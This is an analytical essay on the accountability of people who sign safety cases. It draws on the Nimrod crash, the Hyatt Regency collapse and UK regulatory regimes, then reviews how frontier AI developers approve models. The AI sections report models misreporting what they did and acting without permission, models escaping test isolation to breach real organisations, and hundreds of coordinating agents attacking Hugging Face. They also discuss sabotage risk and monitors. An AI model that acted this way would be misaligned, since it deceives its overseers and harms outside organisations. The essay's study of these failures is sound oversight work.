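BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the ducts as H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Many of the unfinished entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

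The project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully. Instead, it let a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision, failed to appoint a proper independent safety auditor, and signed off BAE Systems' work. It then had to judge the remaining risks itself, and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the Ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely. His Review is more damaging, because it shows that the Ministry's own staff considered the fatal hazard after the handover and accepted it.

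QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* notes that one QinetiQ manager had the specific job of making sure the company didn't sign anything it shouldn't.

Anyone who later opened the file would have found approvals from a customer and an independent adviser, with no sign that one had read the reports carelessly and the other had not read them at all. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so people treated the safety case as paperwork. The depot's director would make the same mistake by relying on ten years without a spill.

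### The intelligent customer

Haddon-Cave criticised the Ministry's team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer". An intelligent customer may hire another company for technical work, but knows enough to specify it, question it and recognise a bad answer. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's complaint that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

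Anyone at the handover could have asked some of those questions, such as how many hazards were still open, without knowing anything about ducts. Deciding whether H73 was tolerable required knowing where the fuel could go and how hot the pipes were. A customer that has kept only its administrators has to take the supplier's word on whether a hazard like that is tolerable.

*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. According to the plan, meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. The plan also left out bought-in products, and errors in handling these caused the outbreak. The inspectors noticed neither problem. They needed some idea of how fast a joint of meat cools, but they didn't need to be butchers.

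Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house. He wanted them renamed "Risk Cases" because the old name encouraged people to assume safety. They were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The people who flew and maintained an aircraft would have a major part in writing its Risk Case, and a single register would list its risks. He also recommended discouraging PowerPoint.

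Writing the document in-house is probably the most valuable of these changes, because the people who make a safety case learn more from it than those who read it. However, Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, which is odd because it could leave the regulator judging its own document.

The Military Aviation Authority, a new regulator, began work in April 2010, but the UK Ministry of Defence did not adopt all of his ideas. Its procedure for buying equipment still uses the term "safety case" and says that contractors will often develop and maintain one on a project's behalf, but tells them not to work in isolation and to get significant input from users. The Ministry's current manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

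### Objections to the Review

Accident investigators usually avoid blaming individuals, so that witnesses will speak freely. But Haddon-Cave named ten people, five from the Ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, according to a BBC report copied by News Sniffer. He judged them by whether they had fallen below what one could reasonably expect "given their rank, roles and responsibilities", as quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*. The job that gave someone the authority to sign therefore also affected how strictly he judged them.

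QinetiQ said it would study the report and seek to learn from it, while BAE Systems objected that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* reports. BAE Systems had a point, because although investigators took photographs and recovered recording equipment, enemy forces nearby cut short their work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The coroner also disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel had come from. That uncertainty makes it harder to be sure that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft, but it does not excuse leaving hazards open or signing off reports unread.

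A more troublesome objection comes from a self-published website. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* holds that Haddon-Cave dated the decline in airworthiness to 1998, although he had evidence of a damaging policy from 1987. It argues that the leader of the Nimrod team should have inherited a safety case already under way, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. Another page on the site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that the RAF officer whom Haddon-Cave praised had been in post during three consecutive cuts of 28 per cent to the airworthiness budget. If each cut applied to what the previous one had left, about 37 per cent of the budget remained.

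The site's author is openly partisan and calls the evidence "irrefutable", so these claims need independent confirmation. If they are true, more people share the blame for the loss of the Nimrod, and some of those whom Haddon-Cave criticised had a harder job than he acknowledged, although they would still have had the reports.

### The walkways at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City when two walkways above them collapsed. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

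The walkways hung one above the other at the second and fourth floors. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods, so the upper one did not have to carry the lower one. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods instead. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

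It is like two people hanging from a rope. If both grip the rope, each pair of hands supports one person. If the lower person holds the upper one's ankles instead, the upper person's hands have to support both, though the rope carries the same weight.

The two walkways together weighed about 64 tonnes. If the six connections on each shared its weight equally, each connection would have held roughly 5.4 tonnes in the original design, not counting any people. After the change, each connection on the fourth floor held about 10.7 tonnes. Investigators found that the connections had 60 per cent of the strength required by the city's building code as first designed, and 31 per cent as built. If one connection failed, the others could not take its share, and the whole walkway would fall.

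Smith (1988), in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, describes how the connections went unchecked. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the structural work, said he expected Havens to design them, which was customary. But his drawings looked as though he had already designed them, and they left out loads that Havens would have needed. Havens therefore assumed the engineers had done the design. Each side thought the other had the knowledge, so it seemed to be spread between them when neither had it.

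Duncan had several chances to discover this. When a technician in his firm asked about the second set of rods, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same". He had not made the necessary calculations when he told the architect that the change was safe. He also approved Havens' detailed drawings without examining the fourth-floor connection, although his firm's procedures required a check.

The last chance came when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the engineers to recheck the steel in the whole atrium. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that the "suspended bridges" were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

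### What the seal committed Gillum to

In the United States, a licensed engineer stamps structural drawings with a personal seal, which legally counts as a signature. Gillum's seal was on the Hyatt drawings. After 27 days of hearings and a 442-page decision, Missouri's licensing board revoked his and Duncan's licences and the firm's authority to practise, and they appealed.

Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for the fabricator's drawings, since another company had made them after he applied his seal. He said he had no authority over its employees and so could not accept responsibility for their work. His argument sounds reasonable and resembles the proposal discussed earlier that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

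The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected it. Under state law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans became responsible for the "whole" engineering project, unless the engineer attached a sealed statement listing the documents covered and disclaiming the rest. Gillum had not disclaimed anything. The duty was also non-delegable, so he remained responsible for any work he gave to others.

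The engineers also could not rely on the custom of letting fabricators design connections. Fabricators' employees did not need a licence, so if licensed engineers could hand over the responsibility along with the work, there might be no licensed engineer answerable for important decisions about a building's safety. Judge Smith found it inconceivable that the legislature had intended this.

Missouri law allowed discipline on several grounds, including incompetence, misconduct and dishonesty. The licensing commission found both engineers guilty of "gross negligence", which is worse than an ordinary mistake and which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court accepted that definition and added that the care required rises with the danger, so an oversight that would be merely careless in a low-risk structure can amount to indifference in a 32-tonne walkway over a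 crowded lobby.

The court also held that the engineers would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had broken their duty by the time the owner received an unsafe building. By that reasoning, a system's good record does not prove that the person who signed for it did the job properly.

Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* observes that the court faulted Gillum mainly as a manager, for sealing the crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. The decision concerned licences, not compensation. vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability* explains that people suing engineers have nevertheless tried to use it to argue that the seal alone creates a legal duty towards them, which goes well beyond what the court had to decide.

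### A duty to understand

In both cases, the investigators treated the signature as the reason the signer should have understood what they signed, not as evidence that they had. Because QinetiQ's staff had signed the reports, they deserved criticism for not reading them.

A signature can therefore create a duty to understand a system without showing that anyone has fulfilled it. People who rely on a safety case often infer from a senior engineer's signature that the engineer understood the system, but they can safely infer only whom to ask about it.

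A later Missouri case shows how a signer can fulfil the duty. The engineer Bruce Bird had sealed building plans that an architect had largely drafted, and the licensing board wanted to discipline him because the architect had not worked under his supervision. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, Wolff wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court, which ruled for Bird. Bird had reviewed the plans and changed them to meet the city's requirements before sealing them, so he had properly taken responsibility for work that someone else began. The review mattered much more than who had drawn the plans, since Gillum had lost his licence after sealing drawings from his own firm.

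Understanding would not have protected Gillum completely, however, because the court also held him responsible for Duncan's failings, whatever he himself had done. A careful signatory may still have to answer for a colleague's bad work, and so has reason to choose colleagues carefully and, even more, to check their work.

### What three British regimes ask of the signatory

British rules now impose quite different duties on people who approve safety documents in defence, in healthcare software and in self-driving vehicles.

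In **defence**, the person who authorises a safety case report accepts the project's safety risks. Under the UK Ministry of Defence procedure, there should be evidence that people in key roles were competent for them. The authoriser may rely on contractors, a project safety committee and an independent auditor, but before signing must make sure that the project has resolved any deficiencies they raised. For land equipment, the person who will be accountable for operating it also signs. This makes it harder for the buyers to accept a risk on soldiers' behalf without the commander's knowledge.

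The Ministry's safety regulator can respond to failures with anything from a request for corrective action to the removal of someone's personal authorisation. These measures work only on people the Ministry can discipline. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2023) warns that its procurement organisation could not effectively hold a contractor to account for failing in a delegated safety role, because the Ministry's internal policies bind contractors only where a contract says so. After the Nimrod accident, it makes sense for the person who signs to be someone in the Ministry.

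The Ministry also now claims slightly less for the safety case approach. The version of the procedure written before the Review (UK Ministry of Defence, 2007) said that the approach "will ensure" that people recognise important safety information. The current version says that it "should ensure" this.

For health software, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, who approves the clinical safety case report. Under the 2018 edition, the officer must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. NHS England has since had the standard under review, so an officer should check which edition applies before signing.

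The officer is a clinician and may know little about programming. If a prescribing system lists two drugs with similar names next to each other, a nurse would immediately see how someone on a night shift could choose the wrong one. A programmer might miss this because the list is correctly sorted. The officer has to rely on engineers to estimate how likely a software fault is, but is well placed to judge what the fault could do to a patient. The standard sets no prison sentence for a bad approval. The more realistic personal risk is probably losing professional registration, and with it the right to practise.

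The **Automated Vehicles Act 2024** sets the heaviest penalty. A company that wants approval for a self-driving vehicle must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. The Act also provides for a nominated individual who is responsible for the safety information the company gives the government. If the company withholds safety information or supplies information that is false or misleading, the nominated individual can be prosecuted as well as the company. The sentence can be up to two years in prison, and much longer if the offence leads to death or serious injury.

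A nominated individual who took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence has a defence. Suppose the company's engineers know that its cars sometimes fail to detect cyclists at dusk, but leave this out of a report. A nominated individual who asked about poor light, checked some of the data and received a false answer might well escape conviction, while one who never asked would have a much weaker defence. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not yet had to decide how much checking is enough.

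| | Competence | Whom the signer may rely on | What the signer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Suited to the delegated role | Contractors, safety committee, independent auditor | Losing the authority to sign |
| NHS software | Registered clinician who knows risk management | The manufacturer's engineers and testers | Professional registration |
| Self-driving vehicles | The Act mainly tests the company | Colleagues, if the signer takes reasonable precautions | Prosecution and prison |

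These duties involve different kinds of understanding. The defence signatory accepts a risk, the clinician judges what the system could do to patients, and the nominated individual answers for the truth of what the company has said. An honest nominated individual could meet that duty with only a moderate understanding of how the car drives. None of the three regimes requires signers to show anyone before signing that they understand the particular system, which the depot's director did by explaining the safety case to its authors.

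### Is the signatory a scapegoat?

Heavier penalties will not help if the signer has no realistic chance of understanding the system. An organisation could give its engineers too little time and money, have one of them sign a document too long to read, and then use the signature to blame that engineer and protect everyone else when the system fails.

The Nimrod case gives this objection some support. From 1998 the Ministry reorganised repeatedly and tried to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20 per cent in five years. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of part of the Review, says that the ageing fleet needed more care during this period, while the airworthiness system grew weaker. Aerossurance quotes a former senior officer who told Haddon-Cave that airworthiness had once come first, but that by 2004 an ambitious officer needed above all to keep spending under control, so spending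 a month reading hazard reports probably did not help anyone's career.

Haddon-Cave took account of this. He directed much of his criticism at the people who had signed, but he also criticised two heads of defence logistics who had presided over the cuts. The Defence Secretary apologised on the day the Review was published, saying in a statement carried by WiredGov that it had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty".

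The usual reply to the objection is that signatories can refuse to sign, which only requires them to notice that they don't understand the system. The leader of the Nimrod team told the inquest that the aircraft would not have been passed as safe if the team had known in 2004 what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. That is surely true, but the criticism is that the team could have known in 2004 that many of the hazards were still open, even though it could not have known that XV230 would catch fire.

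The rules often support a refusal, too. *Airworthiness delegation*, on the website that criticises the Review, reproduces a letter from the 1990s in which the RAF's chief engineer gave a subordinate authority over aircraft and ordered him to act immediately on anything that "casts doubt on the airworthiness or safety" of them. In Missouri, engineers don't have to seal incomplete documents, and the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* lets them disclaim documents they don't want to answer for.

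A disclaimer can make a system safer, even though it may look like a way of avoiding responsibility. The disaster could happen only because nobody noticed that the connections had no designer. If Gillum had stated under seal that his firm had not designed them, the architect and the owner would have known that somebody else needed to.

Refusal has weaknesses too. A project manager who has announced the opening date may find a more obliging signatory. The person who refused then avoids blame, but the people under the walkway are still in danger. A refusal protects the public only if the organisation has to record it and the next person asked to sign has to read and answer the reasons. An engineer who would lose their job by refusing also has little practical freedom to refuse.

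Removal should also be considered separately from blame. The Missouri court stressed that a licence is taken away to protect the public, not to punish the engineer. The Independent reported that after the Review, the RAF moved officers Haddon-Cave had criticised to posts without safety duties. Someone overwhelmed by an impossible workload may deserve sympathy and no blame, but should still stop signing safety cases until the workload changes.

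The objection is therefore a valid criticism of some organisations, but it does not excuse signatories in general. When a signer had neither the time to read the document nor a real chance to refuse, an inquiry should look mainly at whoever put the signer in that position. It is much harder to see Gillum as a scapegoat, because he ran the firm, he could have disclaimed responsibility for the connections, and the owner had paid his firm extra to look at them again.

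## Signing for a frontier AI model

Gillum could not deny that the seal on the Hyatt drawings was his. At an AI company, outsiders may not know who approved a model. The leading developers publish rules for deciding whether to train or release a model, but only some of those rules identify who decides.

### Who decides

OpenAI has separate rules for releasing models and for training them. Release falls under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. The company must write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is especially useful because approvers can then watch for them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, makes recommendations, and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate".

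The framework does not name an approver or set a minimum for what an approver must have read. It refers readers to an appendix of the company's older Preparedness Framework for more detail. In a post about updating that older framework, OpenAI says the group's guidance goes to "OpenAI Leadership" for a final decision.

The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The newer one includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the term means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A leader told that a model poses no risk of severe harm should ask which definition the speaker is using.

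The rules for training are newer and stricter. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the guidelines. Once the safety case is finished, someone else writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and assessing the risk independently. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

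The dissent report gives someone the job of challenging the case, a role Kelly found missing from many safety cases. The vetoes are a good idea too, but the leaders may all rely on the same summary, like the six managers who trusted one stress calculation. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having each leader record what they personally checked.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is clearer about who approves. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly released models and some of its internal ones. Company experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then give "final review and approval". They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The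 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level", meaning that it could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company's governance bodies judge the case, so there may be no single signatory.

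| | OpenAI, training | OpenAI, release | Anthropic, Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The training team | Staff whom the framework does not name | In-house experts |
| Who reviews | The author of the dissent report | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts | Colleagues, usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who approves | Senior leaders, each with a veto | "Leadership" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
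| What the approver must have read or understood | No minimum reported | No minimum in the Governance Framework | No minimum beyond "final review" |

The last row matters because the documents are long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a personal blog, the risk report itself is 186 pages long. A chief executive could approve it after reading only the executive summary without breaking any rule in the policy.

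Under Anthropic's policy, approval does not always mean "safe enough". If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to a danger that its competitors would create anyway. The board and the Trust must then approve the report as well. Requiring more signatures for this argument is sensible because it is much easier to abuse, since a company can make it without showing that its own models are safe.

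Some models fail these reviews. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The previous model was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Refusing one release is easier when another will follow soon, but frequent releases also leave less time to examine each model.

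### Sixteen answers to a survey

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. An AI system that could do the work of a large research team might advance weapons or AI development faster than governments could respond. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

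METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lets readers trace that claim to its evidence. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The company used AI research as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields, and concluded that the model could not automate AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to still be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

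The survey's 16 participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

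In fact, one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that does not amount to a "no". METR thought the accurate result was that 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered.

A bigger problem was the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 45 per cent or 1 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not have supported "very low".

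METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey stated that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have contacted anyone who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

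The argument also had a gap at a higher level than the survey. Progress could speed up enormously even if AI research were not fully automated, for example if an AI system did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of the research. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which METR thought likely but Anthropic had only assumed.

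METR had considerable access. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of the company's research, and let it talk to staff in a shared online channel. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. But it does not list interviews with the 16 participants among its evidence, so it apparently could not question them as the depot's director could question the fitter.

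METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which no one had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. This was reasonable in the spring, and evidence from public use can justify keeping a model in service. But that evidence did not yet exist in February, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

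The review led to small corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not directly answered, and to describe the improvements as "modest". METR wrote one review of the 27 April version of the report and another that assumed these changes. The second still lists the survey's coarse answers and the gap in the argument as significant issues. METR's suggestions for next time include a "very unlikely" option below 1 per cent, more participants and more neutral wording.

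An approver could have found the main flaw by asking what the lowest possible answer was. Like asking how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open, this takes no technical knowledge. But the approver would have to read beyond the sentence that begins "none of the participants", which is the sentence most likely to reach an executive summary.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers often test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by letting it try one in an artificial environment. Such a test needs its own small safety argument, that the model cannot cause harm because nothing it can reach is real.

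In 2026 this proved false at several companies. On 31 July the news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story.

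A developer may hire another company to write the task for such a test or to run the computers. Whoever writes the task may assume that the network is closed, while the people who run the network may assume that the task never gives a model reason to look beyond the machines they have listed. Under the UK Ministry of Defence standard, the two sides would compare these assumptions before the test.

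The assumption of isolation failed in these incidents, but it may still have been recorded. A contractor can promise a closed network in writing and then set one option wrongly. It would therefore help if, before each test, a third person checked the promise by trying to reach the outside world from where the model runs. It would also help to know within minutes when a test has gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, although the earliest dated from April.

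OpenAI's largest incident involved a second failure of isolation. In July its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An analysis of each agent separately would have missed this. Clymer and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that developers assess what several subsystems could do together.

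OpenAI has since disconnected the systems it uses to train frontier models from the live internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to get out of these systems or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are much better evidence of isolation than a network diagram, although they reveal only the weaknesses those models could find.

DT Next reports that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. A hazard analysis could have recorded the warning in a table, but the executives had already read it. Requiring someone to answer a written objection before work continues, as the dissent report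 does, might have made more difference.

### Keeping an approval current

An approval at the petrol depot might last for years. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it nine weeks later, on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

A developer can write a safety case that also covers future models. Anthropic tried this in its first report on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly work against the people using it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued that the risk from two existing models was very low and extended the argument to future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but someone must then judge whether each new model falls within that scope, and a judgement that it does effectively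 approves the model.

The other way is to keep revising the case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that partly automates the revisions. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. If an indicator leaves its permitted range, the software flags the claim.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a monitoring program catches at least 95 per cent of a model's unauthorised actions. Every week, testers plant 200 such actions. After an update to the model, the program catches only 176 of them, or 88 per cent. The software marks that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the signatory. Without the indicator, the 95 per cent figure might stay in the document until the next scheduled review.

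Anthropic's August report gives an example of a control failing unnoticed for months. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers, and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Whoever approved the earlier rating had relied on a control that was not fully working. An indicator of how much traffic the classifiers screened might have revealed the gap within days.

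Indicators work only for claims that someone can measure. Nobody can put a weekly figure on the assumption that AI research will be automated before other fields, although METR suggested tracking leading indicators such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research. Even if software keeps a document up to date, the signatory's knowledge of it can be six months old. A system that revises the argument should also tell the signatory in plain words what has changed and which earlier answer is no longer right.

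The developers' own rules for renewing an approval work on very different timescales, and the fastest concern individual alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models as they work. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. After the Hugging Face attack, the company also assessed paused work item by item before letting it resume. Under the September guidelines, as 卜 summarises them, a newly found weakness that might invalidate a safety case triggers a prepared plan to pause all training that depends on that case.

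The documents change much more slowly. Under its policy, Anthropic must produce an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. If Anthropic is slow to make that determination, the analysis is delayed too. The regular Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

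For models covered by the European AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can decide against an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, but a company that releases models every few weeks often has another on the way, and people may keep using the old model for a long time.

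The rules for approval change too. Anthropic (2026) publicly logs changes to its policy, which went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also admits in the log that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had begun to require judgements "more subjective than we would like". An approval should therefore state which version of the rules the approver applied, as well as which model and which version of the report it covers. Reports can change as well. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of another Anthropic report, dated three weeks apart, and expected the public version to change to match the later one.

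### When the author leaves

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay in the Atlantic. He argues that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards like those that protect nuclear plants and busy airports from human error.

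OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Whoever is right about the culture, the company lost someone who had probably seen more of how its safety reports were written than almost anyone else. His successor can read all 12 reports, but they are unlikely to include the doubts he resolved in conversation or the names of colleagues whose first answers he had learned to question.

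Approvers also leave. Anthropic's policy keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer filled but does not specify what a new officer must learn about the reports the last one approved. The OpenAI leader responsible for a training run might move to another job while the model is still in use. A new approver could explain the current safety case to its authors, as the depot's director did, and then either sign it again or restrict the model's use until ready to sign. This would take little extra time because models change so quickly that much of the case is due for revision anyway.

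People who have no role in approving a release can also hold knowledge of the system. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive was not closely involved. This division of labour is ordinary, but if "leadership" makes the final decision on a release, those leaders need to hear from the president and the security officer first.

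### Letting outsiders in

Risk Reports make developers more open, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that one of the 16 had not answered the question.

Anthropic requires an outside review only when the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. The Trust can also ask for a review, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

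The timing of the outside review is less satisfactory. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The board and the Trust normally see the report only after the chief executive has approved it, so outside criticism can arrive more than a month after that approval. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see a report.

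Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's pilot review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the review. METR wants Anthropic's control over the publication of future reviews limited to redacting sensitive information. METR is right, because when a company can veto reviews, readers cannot tell whether it has blocked a less favorable one.

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company for a longer period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could have read the five follow-up conversations instead of summaries of them, or asked the people who built a test environment how they knew it was closed. But like a signatory who spends two years with the design team, evaluators may grow reluctant to criticise the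 people they work beside. METR had already tried working across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

Within weeks, a public dispute arose over how freely employees may talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The three replied in an open letter that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal would frighten their remaining colleagues. They also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to follow its models' reasoning.

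Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's response of 9 October. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. It also said it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

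A company has good reasons to control what information it releases, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. METR works under a nondisclosure agreement. But an evaluator who can speak only to people the company has chosen will mostly learn what the company wants to say. The shared channel that Anthropic set up for METR is a reasonable example to follow, because staff who answered questions there knew they had permission. OpenAI could settle much of the argument about future cases by stating in its contracts which employees may talk to the assessors, about what, and whose approval they don't need. Until it does, careful employees may decide it is safer not to talk to the assessors.

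Anthropic also gives at least 200 of its employees the final Risk Report without redactions. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. Any of the 16 survey participants who read the February report could have checked the sentence about their own answers.

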